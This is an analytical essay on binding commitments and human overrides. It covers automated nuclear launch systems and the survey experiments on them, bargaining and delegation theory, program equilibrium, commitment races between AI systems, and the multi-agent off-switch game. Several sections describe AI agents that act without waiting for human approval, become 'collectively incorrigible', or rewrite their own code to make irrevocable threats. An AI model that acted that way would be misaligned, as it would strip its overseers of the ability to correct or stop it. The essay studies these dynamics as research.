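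Even if they had adopted it, the United States might not have believed them. The Soviet Union's 1982 declaration that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons met considerable skepticism. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and one of Thompson's main sources, accepted that Perimeter was designed for self-deterrence, but wondered whether it could also deter future enemies if they knew about it (Thompson 2009).

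### Automated threats in survey experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz argued that a leader could make a nuclear threat more believable by having a computer carry it out, because the computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. No state has used an automated launch system to coerce another, so they tested the argument with three survey experiments, registering their predictions in advance.

The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of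 strike aircraft.

Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support British forces joining NATO in crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
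|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 members of Parliament |
| **Date** | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Fear of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

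In Study 1, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the threat Putin controlled. Overall support for crossing the line still stayed between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this was because some participants felt bound by NATO's promise to defend its members and others thought Russia was bluffing.

In Study 1, the description of the automated threat included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence, because a real system might well include an override, and also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. The automated threat was still more credible. Support for crossing the line again moved in the predicted direction, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence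 of an effect.

This change doesn't show how an override would affect a threat. Participants in Study 2 still read that the response would be "completely automated", and no participant in any of the three studies read that Putin could cancel the launch. Participants may have assumed he couldn't. A direct test would compare two automated systems, one with an override and one without.

In Study 3, each member of Parliament read both versions in random order because the sample was too small to divide into groups. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. If they didn't think the automated system was more likely to launch, something other than a more credible threat must have made them more cautious.

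Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which requires Putin to have been unable to override the machine. The members may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, which was unfamiliar and could not be reasoned with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

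The results on accidents also complicate the case for automation. A threat works only if its target expects to be safer by complying. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived risk of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by over 13 points if it did not. If the two answers are comparable, participants thought an automated system was more dangerous whatever NATO did, so automation gave no greater reason to stay out of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still make a target back down. That would be reasonable if Russia responded by switching the system off, but otherwise the risk of an accident would remain.

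Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that automation would also have disadvantages for Russia, making it seem more threatening, increasing support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. In Study 1, automation had none of these effects when compared with the explicit threat that Putin controlled, perhaps because that threat was already alarming enough. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compares the automated threat with an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. In that comparison, the automated threat had all three effects on the public. It was also more credible and effective than the ambiguous threat, but so was the explicit threat under human control.

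The most important limit on these results is that participants did not have to decide whether to believe Putin, because they read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would first have to convince its rival that the machine exists and that nobody will stop it.

Schwartz and Horowitz discuss this problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article in War on the Rocks. States are very unlikely to show a launch system's source code to an enemy, who might find a weakness in it. They also have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state's claim about its system would be more believable if the state were losing a war, or if its ruler were an autocrat known to distrust his own military. Spies and intercepted messages might also help confirm the claim.

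They add that the rival does not need to be certain. This is plausible when a collision would be catastrophic. In the game of chicken, the rival yields only if he is more than 80% sure that the override is gone, but if his payoff from a collision were −95 instead of 0, he would yield at anything above 4%. By that standard, though, the threat under Putin's control should already have deterred members who put the chance of nuclear use at 39%. Those who still wanted to cross the line must have either cared a great deal about defending an ally or reasoned differently than the model assumes.

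The experiments are modest evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, and weaker evidence that it does so by limiting a leader's ability to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and oppose building such systems.

### The American debate

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. As Schwartz and Horowitz explain the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an attack might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. If an automated system could guarantee a response, an enemy would have less reason to attack.

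This is mainly an argument about survival. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter attacks on the United States, and few people doubt that a surviving president would respond to one. The case for automation as a commitment is strongest for threats that a leader would probably not carry out, such as Putin's in the Estonian scenario. For a state that only wants to deter an attack on itself, a command system that can survive one may be enough.

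Critics argue that an automated system would sometimes be wrong and that nobody could correct it in time. Schwartz and Horowitz point to faulty flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars in stock value in minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city would not. A system built with machine learning could be harder to understand than one with fixed rules, and its designers would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on. Hackers might be able to start a war or prevent retaliation. Even writers who see advantages in nuclear automation generally accept that removing people from the decision would be very risky.

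On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Checks of the equipment and software found no fault, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even at such a tense time, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system was still unreliable. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

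Schwartz and Horowitz say that Petrov decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command, and that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had. Podvig concludes that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated". In his account, the alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, along with Petrov's assessment, and officers there would probably have recognized it as false without him. At most, they could have had the leaders issue the preliminary command, after which they would have waited for nuclear explosions.

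If Podvig is right, the case for human control does not depend on one exceptional officer. The Soviet procedure gave people several chances to reject a false alarm, and it required more than a warning before a launch. The system in the Estonian scenario has neither protection, because a computer fires as soon as its sensors detect a missile launch or strike aircraft. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could set off this system, but it would not have set off Perimeter, which also required a nuclear explosion and a loss of communication with the leadership.

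What triggers a dead hand matters as much as whether it is automatic. A system that responds before the first warheads land must rely on early warning, which can be wrong. Waiting for explosions can avoid most false alarms, but only works if enough weapons survive the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that making weapons more likely to survive an attack is the surest defense against another state's automated threats, and that it would reduce the temptation to automate one's own. It also lets a government cope with short warning times without giving up the power to correct mistakes.

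In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it, whereas automated centers would presumably have followed it. But human judgment can also weaken a commitment to retaliate, because officers might question a genuine order too, and an enemy could hope that they would.

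The break-even error rate is tiny when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Nobody could show by testing that an automated system was that reliable, because tests could not reproduce a real nuclear attack.

By late 2026, work in the United States focused on AI to help people interpret warnings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes efforts to combine satellite and radar data and to filter out false missile tracks. Such tools could prevent another false alarm like the one in 1983. But an AI system may detect a launch correctly and still not know enough about the political situation, which was a large part of Petrov's reasoning, to judge whether the launch is an attack. Officers may also trust the computer too much, a tendency known as automation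 bias, and an officer who always accepts its assessment never uses the power to override it.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of their use, and that Russia has not. They do not say whether India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan has made one.

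Russia also has a history of semi-automated launch, through its Perimeter system. In 2009, Thompson told KPBS that Perimeter still existed but was not on hair-trigger alert. Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have written these statements partly to make an attacker less certain how Russia would respond. He sees no sign that its basic procedures have changed.

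The existing pledges are fairly weak. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal, and they propose a binding treaty that more nuclear states would sign and write into their own laws. A promise of human control can mean anything from a leader making the whole decision to an officer having seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

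Under any such agreement, a state that had promised human control would have to convince others that it still has an override, whereas a state that wants to threaten others must convince them that it has none. In both cases, the evidence is in software that the state will not let its rivals inspect. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that compliance with a treaty might be impossible to verify, but they still favor one because a state caught automating its launch decisions would face worse consequences if it had formally and publicly promised not to.

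## When several principals bind their agents at once

A principal gains from binding her AI agent because her rival can still give way. If the rival has bound his agent too, neither side can give way, and they could face a milder version of the clash that Kahn expected between two doomsday machines.

### Both sides bind

In an invented extension of the game of chicken, the principal and her rival each decide before play whether to bind their delegate to hold, and neither learns the other's decision until both have decided. If both bind their delegates, the delegates collide and each side gets 0. If only one does, the other side yields. If neither does, they leave the choice to chance as before, and each can expect 5/3.

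| | Rival binds | Rival stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal binds** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Principal stays free** | 1, 5 | 5/3, 5/3 |

This is another game of chicken, except that mutual restraint now brings only 5/3 instead of 3. In two of its equilibria, one side binds and the other doesn't. In the third, both choose at random. Let *b* be the probability that the rival binds. Binding brings the principal 5(1 − *b*) on average, and staying free brings her *b* + (5/3)(1 − *b*). She will leave the choice to chance only if these are equal:

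5 − 5*b* = 5/3 − 2*b*/3, so *b* = 10/13.

Each side therefore binds about three times in four and expects a payoff of 5 × 3/13 = 15/13, or about 1.15. Both bind, and so collide, in 100/169 of plays. Neither binds in 9/169, and they collide in 4/9 of those, which adds 4/169 and brings the total to 104/169, or about 62%. If neither side could bind a delegate, they would collide 44% of the time.

The power to bind an agent is worth 10/3 to a principal when only she has it, but when both principals have it, each is about half a point worse off. Both would gain by giving it up together, but neither would want to give it up alone, because a principal who visibly could not bind her agent would face a rival who always bound his, and she would get 1.

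If a collision were much worse, both principals would be more careful, but the power to bind their agents would still make collisions more frequent. With a collision payoff of −95 instead of 0, they would collide about once in 2,400 plays if they could not bind their agents and about once in 1,200 if they could.

These collisions happen because neither side can see what the other has done. If the principal could bind first and prove it, her rival would stay unbound and yield, and they would never collide. That gives each of them a reason to bind first. An override would also prevent a collision, even if only one side had kept it. But the side that used it would get 1 while the other got 5, so each would prefer the other to keep it.

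### How rational parties fail to agree

Bargaining theorists have studied the same problem in negotiations over how to divide a sum of money. Crawford (1982) formalized Schelling's idea. Each party announces a demand and only afterwards learns how much it would lose by backing down, but it never learns the other's loss. If the demands conflict, each must decide whether to back down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that the parties may end up with no deal. When a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of this.

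Disagreement becomes unavoidable when most people can back down easily, probably because an aggressive demand then seems worth the risk, as the other party will likely be able to retreat. If both parties take that risk, they will occasionally both find that they can't back down. In Muthoo's model, by contrast, everyone knows the costs of backing down, and the parties make compatible demands. An owner whose AI agent obeys most orders to stop, but not all, is closer to Crawford's case, because when she makes her demand, she doesn't know whether she will be able to withdraw it.

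Disagreement is possible even without this uncertainty. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) restates an argument by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) that a party who commits at all will commit to demanding everything. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points and will split them equally if neither commits. A party that commits loses 1 point. If only one party commits, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both commit to incompatible demands, neither gets any of the 100 points, and each still loses 1 point.

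Nobody would pay to commit to 50 or less, since staying flexible is always better. So a party who commits must expect any committed opponent to demand more than 50. Committing to 60 is then worse than taking a gamble with a 60% chance of committing to 100 and a 40% chance of staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, committing to 60 brings 59, while the gamble brings 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 50 = 79.4 on average. Against a committed opponent, committing to 60 always loses 1, while the gamble loses at most 0.6 on average. The same argument rules out every other demand between 50 and 100.

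The parties are left with two options, demanding everything or staying flexible. There are again two equilibria in which one side takes everything, and a third in which both randomize. In the third, each commits 98% of the time, they destroy the whole sum 96% of the time, and each expects to get 1 point. The outcome is worse when committing takes fewer points. If it took 10 points instead of 1, each would commit 80% of the time and expect 10 points. AI could therefore worsen the outcome just by making it easier to bind a delegate.

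When attempts to commit sometimes fail, the equilibria in which one side gives way can disappear. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and that the principal is sure her rival will try. If she stays flexible, she gets half the points when his attempt fails, which is 5 on average. If she tries too, she gets everything when only her attempt succeeds and half when both fail, for an average of 9.5, minus the 1 point deducted for trying. She therefore does better by trying. He reasons the same way, so both attempts succeed 81% of the time and the whole sum is destroyed. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the main lesson of the 2008 paper is that such clashes may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt commitments only before they negotiate and the attempts may fail. In the example, the equilibria in which one side gives way return only when the success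 rate reaches about 98%.

### When commitments are weaker or the parties meet again

These results depend on what happens after a clash. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) analyses a model in which commitments lapse at random and negotiators can then make new ones. The outcome is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, so a clash delays the deal but does not permanently prevent it.

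Commitments that usually fail do much less damage. In the 100-point example, if each attempt to commit succeeded only 10% of the time, both sides would still try, but they would clash just 1% of the time. Tatur proves a related result in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. As both parties' power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalized Nash bargaining solution, which allows for differences in bargaining power.

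Parties who deal with each other repeatedly may have a reason to make moderate demands. In Pei's own model, two players divide a new sum in every period, and each division becomes the default for the next period if neither commits. A player who stays flexible saves the cost of committing but risks an opponent who demands everything and sets a lasting precedent. Committing to exactly half protects against this. Pei shows that if the players are patient enough and the cost of committing is low enough, both commit to half in almost every period in some equilibria. The game also has wasteful equilibria, so fair commitments are possible but not guaranteed.

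In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta also finds that bargainers agree immediately when they are "familiar", his term for bargainers who will not stay in an arrangement that both could improve by renegotiating. Two companies with a long relationship might behave like this, but AI agents that meet once and cannot depart from their instructions probably would not.

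With more than two parties, the outcome depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a certain amount. If everyone must agree, at least one equilibrium always wastes some of the gains, and in large groups every equilibrium does. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave a stubborn member out of the deal, which makes stubbornness risky.

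### An experiment with one and two committed sides

People may also be less aggressive than these models assume. Chlaß and Miettinen ran their experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany, who each played 16 rounds, always against a new partner. In each round, a pair divided 12 euros. The proposer offered the responder some amount, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

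A third of the students played this ordinary ultimatum game. For another third, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below an amount she chose, and the proposer saw her commitment before making his offer. For the rest, both players could commit to a minimum share at the same time, and each then saw the other's commitment. Nobody could withdraw a commitment.

If the players cared only about money, a responder who could commit should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen made the same prediction for the version where both could commit. The proposer has no reason to bind himself, because he can wait to see the responder's commitment and keep whatever is left.

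Responders used the power to commit, but they typically demanded about half. No responder demanded 10 euros, though seven proposers in the ordinary game at some point tried to keep 10 or more. By the last rounds, responders were earning about 3.60 euros in the ordinary game and about 6 in each of the other two. Proposers earned about 6 euros in all three. Chlaß and Miettinen say in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only the responder could commit, but the difference was not significant in their tests.

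When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, contrary to the prediction. At first, some pairs made incompatible commitments and lost most of the money. But they learned quickly, and by the end nearly everyone on both sides was committing to 5 or 6 euros. Deals were then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary ultimatum game, compared with about 21 points when only one side could commit.

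Chlaß and Miettinen think people were responding to how much freedom the other side left them. A responder who demands only half leaves the proposer with reasonable options, so the proposer has less reason to resent her. The students who most often justified their moral judgments by appealing to equal rights behaved as this explanation predicts.

The experiment shows that two-sided commitment need not lead to frequent collisions, but the conditions favored agreement. The players were dividing cash, half was an obvious stopping point, and both sides could commit to demanding half without conflict. The game of chicken has no such middle demand. The students also had 16 rounds to learn, and each mistake cost them a few euros.

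Another experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2024), is less reassuring. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, its responders behaved the same way whether or not they would learn of the proposer's commitment before making their own, so the risk of a clash did not seem to influence them.

### Competing firms

A firm can also bind itself through the way it pays its managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no production costs and choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity. If each manager cares only about profit, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. An owner can make her manager more aggressive by adding a bonus for every unit sold. If the bonuses are *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the first firm produces

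*q*₁ = (1 + 2*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)/3,

and its owner's profit is highest when *λ*₁ = (1 − *λ*₂)/4. If the other firm pays no bonus, she should therefore pay 1/4. If both owners choose their bonuses in this way, each pays 1/5.

| Who pays a sales bonus | Quantities | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| First firm only | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
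| Both firms | 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25 and 2/25 |

The profits follow the same pattern as in Kolumbus and Nisan's example of misreported costs, because a manager with a bonus acts as if production cost less than it does. Both owners again end up worse off, but customers benefit because the price drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) tested whether people fall into this trap. They had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing firms for 15 "years". Each year, the two owners chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with a sales bonus. Everyone saw the chosen contracts before the managers set quantities. Some firms faced the same opponent throughout. Others faced a new one every year, and their managers set quantities either four times a year or once. The market was the one described above,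 with all quantities multiplied by 60.

| Owner's average profit | Theory | Same opponent throughout | New opponent yearly, four choices | New opponent yearly, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner pays a bonus | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Only she pays a bonus | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Only her competitor does | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Both pay a bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |
| **Share of contracts with a bonus** | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |

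Most owners avoided the trap because the bonus was unprofitable, not because they showed restraint. According to the theory, a manager without a bonus who faces a manager with one should cut production from 20 to 16. In the experiment, these managers produced between 20.6 and 23.0 on average. Huck and colleagues interpret this as punishment by people who dislike earning less than an aggressive competitor. Because these managers didn't cut production, an owner who paid a bonus got a lower price and less profit than if she had not offered one.

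AI delegates might not protect their owners in this way. Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents had no feelings about fairness, and they gave way to an aggressive competitor. A firm facing such agents would gain by making its own agent aggressive, and the dilemma the students escaped could return. The experiment was also limited to identical firms whose owners chose between two contracts. Huck and colleagues suggest that the theory might be more accurate when firms have different costs and unequal profits are unavoidable.

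Huck and colleagues note that the theoretical prediction depends on how firms compete, among other things. When firms with somewhat different products set prices instead of quantities, delegation can leave both better off. Suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half of its competitor's price, again without production costs. If both managers maximize profit, each charges 2/3 and earns 4/9, or 0.444. An owner now wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, because the competitor will respond to a higher price by raising his own. She can make her manager reluctant by charging him a small penalty for each unit sold.

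Under price competition, if only one owner gives up her override, her profit rises to 0.446 and her competitor's to 0.460. If both do, each firm charges 8/11 and earns 56/121, or 0.463. Both firms gain and their customers pay more. Owners therefore have a reason to help each other give up their overrides when they compete on price, whereas under quantity competition they have a reason to agree to keep them. An authority that wanted to protect the public would be concerned about the first kind of cooperation in price markets and the second in quantity markets.

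### Delegates whose instructions depend on each other

A delegate can treat the other side according to the instructions that side has given its own delegate, instead of being stubborn towards everyone. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that if the delegates' contracts are public, delegates can sustain efficient outcomes that the principals could not reach without them.

In the game of chicken, for example, the principal could pay her delegate a fixed fee only if she gets at least 3. If her rival does the same, both delegates can yield. Neither has a reason to hold, since a payoff of 5 earns him the same fee as 3. If the rival instead sends a delegate who always holds, her delegate can't earn the fee whether he yields or holds, so he loses nothing by holding. If he does hold, the rival gets 0. A weakness of this arrangement is that the delegates do the right thing only because they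 have no reason to do otherwise.

Computer programs can make the dependence explicit. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. A program for chicken could yield if the other program is identical to it and hold otherwise. Two copies of it both yield, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that holds, and can then get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so both yielding becomes an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game.

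This requires each side to be able to read the program that will actually act for the other, because secret instructions would bring back the original game. The programs must also recognize each other. Two programs with the same purpose but slightly different wording would fail to cooperate if each cooperated only with an exact copy of itself. A program could instead analyse what the other one does, but that is much harder when the other is an AI agent built on a large language model than when it is a few lines of code.

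The principals must also give up their overrides. Conditional instructions are safer than unconditional ones because they lead to a collision only if the other side does not match them, but neither kind is credible if the principal can take it back.

Even when all these conditions hold, the players must still agree on an equilibrium. Tennenholtz found that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. In chicken, that amount is 1, so the equilibria include one where the first player gets 5 and the second gets 1, one where those payoffs are swapped, and one where each gets 3.

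Suppose the rival submits a program meant to win him a larger share. It holds half the time against a program that is certain to yield, and always holds against any other. If the principal accepts these terms, the rival gets 4 on average and she gets 2, which is still better for her than 1. But if she has already submitted the program that yields only to an identical copy, both programs hold and both players get 0, because they offered to cooperate on different terms. A player who can commit to terms first and show them to the other can again hope that the other will accept.

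### Binding before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the wish to bind first could lead AI systems to commit too early. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation is at stake. So whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control the other.

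Kokotajlo uses "first" mainly to mean that an agent commits before learning of the other's commitment, rather than earlier by the clock. An agent that studies its opponents may discover that one of them is already committed, and will then want to yield. It therefore has a reason to bind itself while it still knows little about them, even though it would make a better commitment if it knew more.

A principal who is testing her delegate has a similar problem. Suppose she would lose 100 if a bound delegate made an error, and a month of testing would reduce the chance of an error from 3% to 1%. By the formula used earlier for a bound delegate, binding is worth 1.85 to her today and 3.95 after the tests. But if her rival binds during that month, she will get only 1. She should skip the tests if she thinks the chance of that is more than 71%. If he expects her to rush, he has the same reason to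 rush, and they could both end up with poorly tested delegates that neither can recall.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, that each think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could have obtained. Years later they meet and become locked in all-out war.

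The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, about 67 and 33, because A could use twice as much. If each party has committed to the standard that favors it, their demands add up to about 117, though both may sincerely believe they are only resisting a bully.

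Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent systems would foresee such an outcome. He answers that the incentive is to commit early, before they become that intelligent. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI system may be able to make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, may be harder to punish, and may care less about its reputation. He says he is not certain the problem is big. His argument is a chain of plausible steps, with no formal model or experiment showing how often a race would start.

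The second agent may not have to give in, because it could follow a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one demands $6. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it accepts slightly less than five times in six. The first agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half, even if it commits earlier. In the dispute between A and B, B thinks A is entitled to 50 units, so B would accept A's demand for 67 slightly less than three times in four. They would then fight about a quarter of the time instead of always.

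This policy of refusal discourages only opponents who consider how others will respond. An agent that has already bound itself to an extreme demand, because it expected most others to submit, will not back down when refused, and both sides will lose. The agent that refuses must also have settled on its policy in advance, or it will be tempted to accept. A principal who wants her agent to follow this policy would have to give up her override here too.

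The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) shows how unsettled the question is. It first argued that a superintelligent AI could easily avoid being influenced by another's commitments by making its own without first simulating the other. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving a more modest claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

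## When rivals' agents act without waiting for approval

A principal who keeps her override can lose much of its benefit if her rivals' agents act without waiting for approval. In the off-switch game, a veto over an action with a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 was worth 0.40 to a human with perfect judgment, assuming she could take her time. Suppose a rival's agent may act while she is deciding, and that she loses 2 if it does. If the chance of this is *a*, the veto is worth 0.40 − 2*a*. Once *a* is above 20%, she does better to let her agent act without asking.

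The principal's veto over individual actions loses value here. She could still switch the agent off or retrain it afterwards, but neither would undo what it had already done.

### Two agents in a cyber crisis

In an early version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI agents monitor cyber threats. Both agents detect signs of a serious weakness in the world's undersea cables, and the possible responses are powerful but risky. Each agent can act immediately, wait for its government's approval or shut itself off.

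| | Second acts | Second waits | Second shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First shuts off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait for approval, the governments can coordinate their response. If only one acts, it protects its own country's infrastructure and delays the other country. If both act, their responses conflict.

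When the other agent is shut off, waiting brings 5 and acting brings 4, so each agent would ask for approval if it were alone. Waiting is also better when the other agent waits, by 6 to 4. But when the other agent acts, waiting brings 2 and acting brings 3. A veto can leave a rational human worse off here, unlike in the single-agent game, because the rival uses the time she spends deciding.

The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In the first, both agents wait, and in the second, both act. Agrawal and colleagues call the two agents collectively incorrigible because the second equilibrium exists. This is a strict standard, since both countries prefer the first equilibrium and neither agent has a reason to depart from it. Acting isn't always the better choice for an agent, so the countries face a problem of coordination and trust.

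The agents don't need to trust each other much for waiting to be the better choice. If the other agent waits with probability *w*, an agent gets 2 + 4*w* on average by waiting and 3 + *w* by acting, so waiting is better whenever *w* is above 1/3. An agent that thought its counterpart equally likely to wait or act would get 4 by waiting and 3.5 by acting. Both will act only if each is fairly sure that the other will. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that developers make conservative assumptions about their adversaries, which could lead both agents to act, but the payoffs alone don't make that likely.

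The payoffs are invented, though, and changing two of them gives quite different games. In the table, the payoff stays at 6 when both wait and at 2 for one that waits while the other acts.

| Payoff from acting while the other waits | Payoff when both act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Both waiting and both acting are equilibria |
| 4 | 1 | Waiting is better whatever the other does |
| 7 | 3 | Acting is better whatever the other does |
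| 7 | 1 | One acts and the other waits, as in chicken |

In the third row, trust would not help, because each agent would act even if it were certain that the other would wait, and both would get 3 instead of 6. So a lot depends on how much a country gains by moving first, which we can't determine from the example.

### An agent that is known not to wait

Suppose the first government removes the approval step, so its agent always acts at once, and the second government knows this. With the original payoffs, the second agent gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so it acts too. Each country gets 3 when it could have had 6.

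The principal gains by binding her delegate in chicken because her rival's best reply is to yield, but in the cyber crisis his best reply is to copy her. Removing the approval step in secret is no better, since she then gets 4 instead of 6 if his agent waits. She gains only if his agent acts without waiting, when she gets 3 instead of 2. A government in this position might give up its veto out of fear, but it has no advantage to gain by doing so.

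The first government would gain from the opposite commitment. If its agent visibly cannot act without approval, the second agent gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. This depends on the same payoffs as before. If acting against an agent that waits brought 7, the rival would exploit the commitment and leave the first government with 2. If a clash were also worse, as in the last row of the table, the first government would be back in a game of chicken and could gain by removing its veto.

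In the model, the agents also choose whether to wait for approval, whereas a principal who removes the approval step makes that choice in advance. An agent that is free to choose can wait when it expects the rival's agent to wait, and act when it expects the rival's agent to act. If it judges the rival well, its principal does better than she would by removing the step. But then she can veto an action only when the agent thinks it worthwhile to ask her. A more obedient agent would ask every time and sometimes get a payoff of 2. The principal, watching her agent wait while the rival's acted, would then be the one tempted to drop the rule.

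### Two agents with one overseer

The general results are in the published version of the paper and concern a different situation. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a single human oversees both agents and that everyone receives the same payoff. The agents may disagree only about what that payoff will be. The payoff is *u*₁ if only the first agent acts, *u*₂ if only the second does, 0 if neither does, and some combination of *u*₁ and *u*₂ if both do. When an agent waits, the human, who knows the true values, chooses among the options still open. As in the single-agent game, she makes more mistakes when *β* is higher.

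If the two values add up, agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. This holds for any number of agents and almost any beliefs. Whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to the value of each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice.

If the values combine in some other way, the first agent has to consider what Agrawal and colleagues call its marginal contribution, which is how much its action would change the result given that the second agent is acting. They prove that the first agent will still wait only if this contribution meets the same condition as a single agent's action, which for normally distributed beliefs is |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

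With a standard deviation of 1 and a *β* of 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait for approval when it is alone. But if the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the agent expects to contribute 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it acts without asking.

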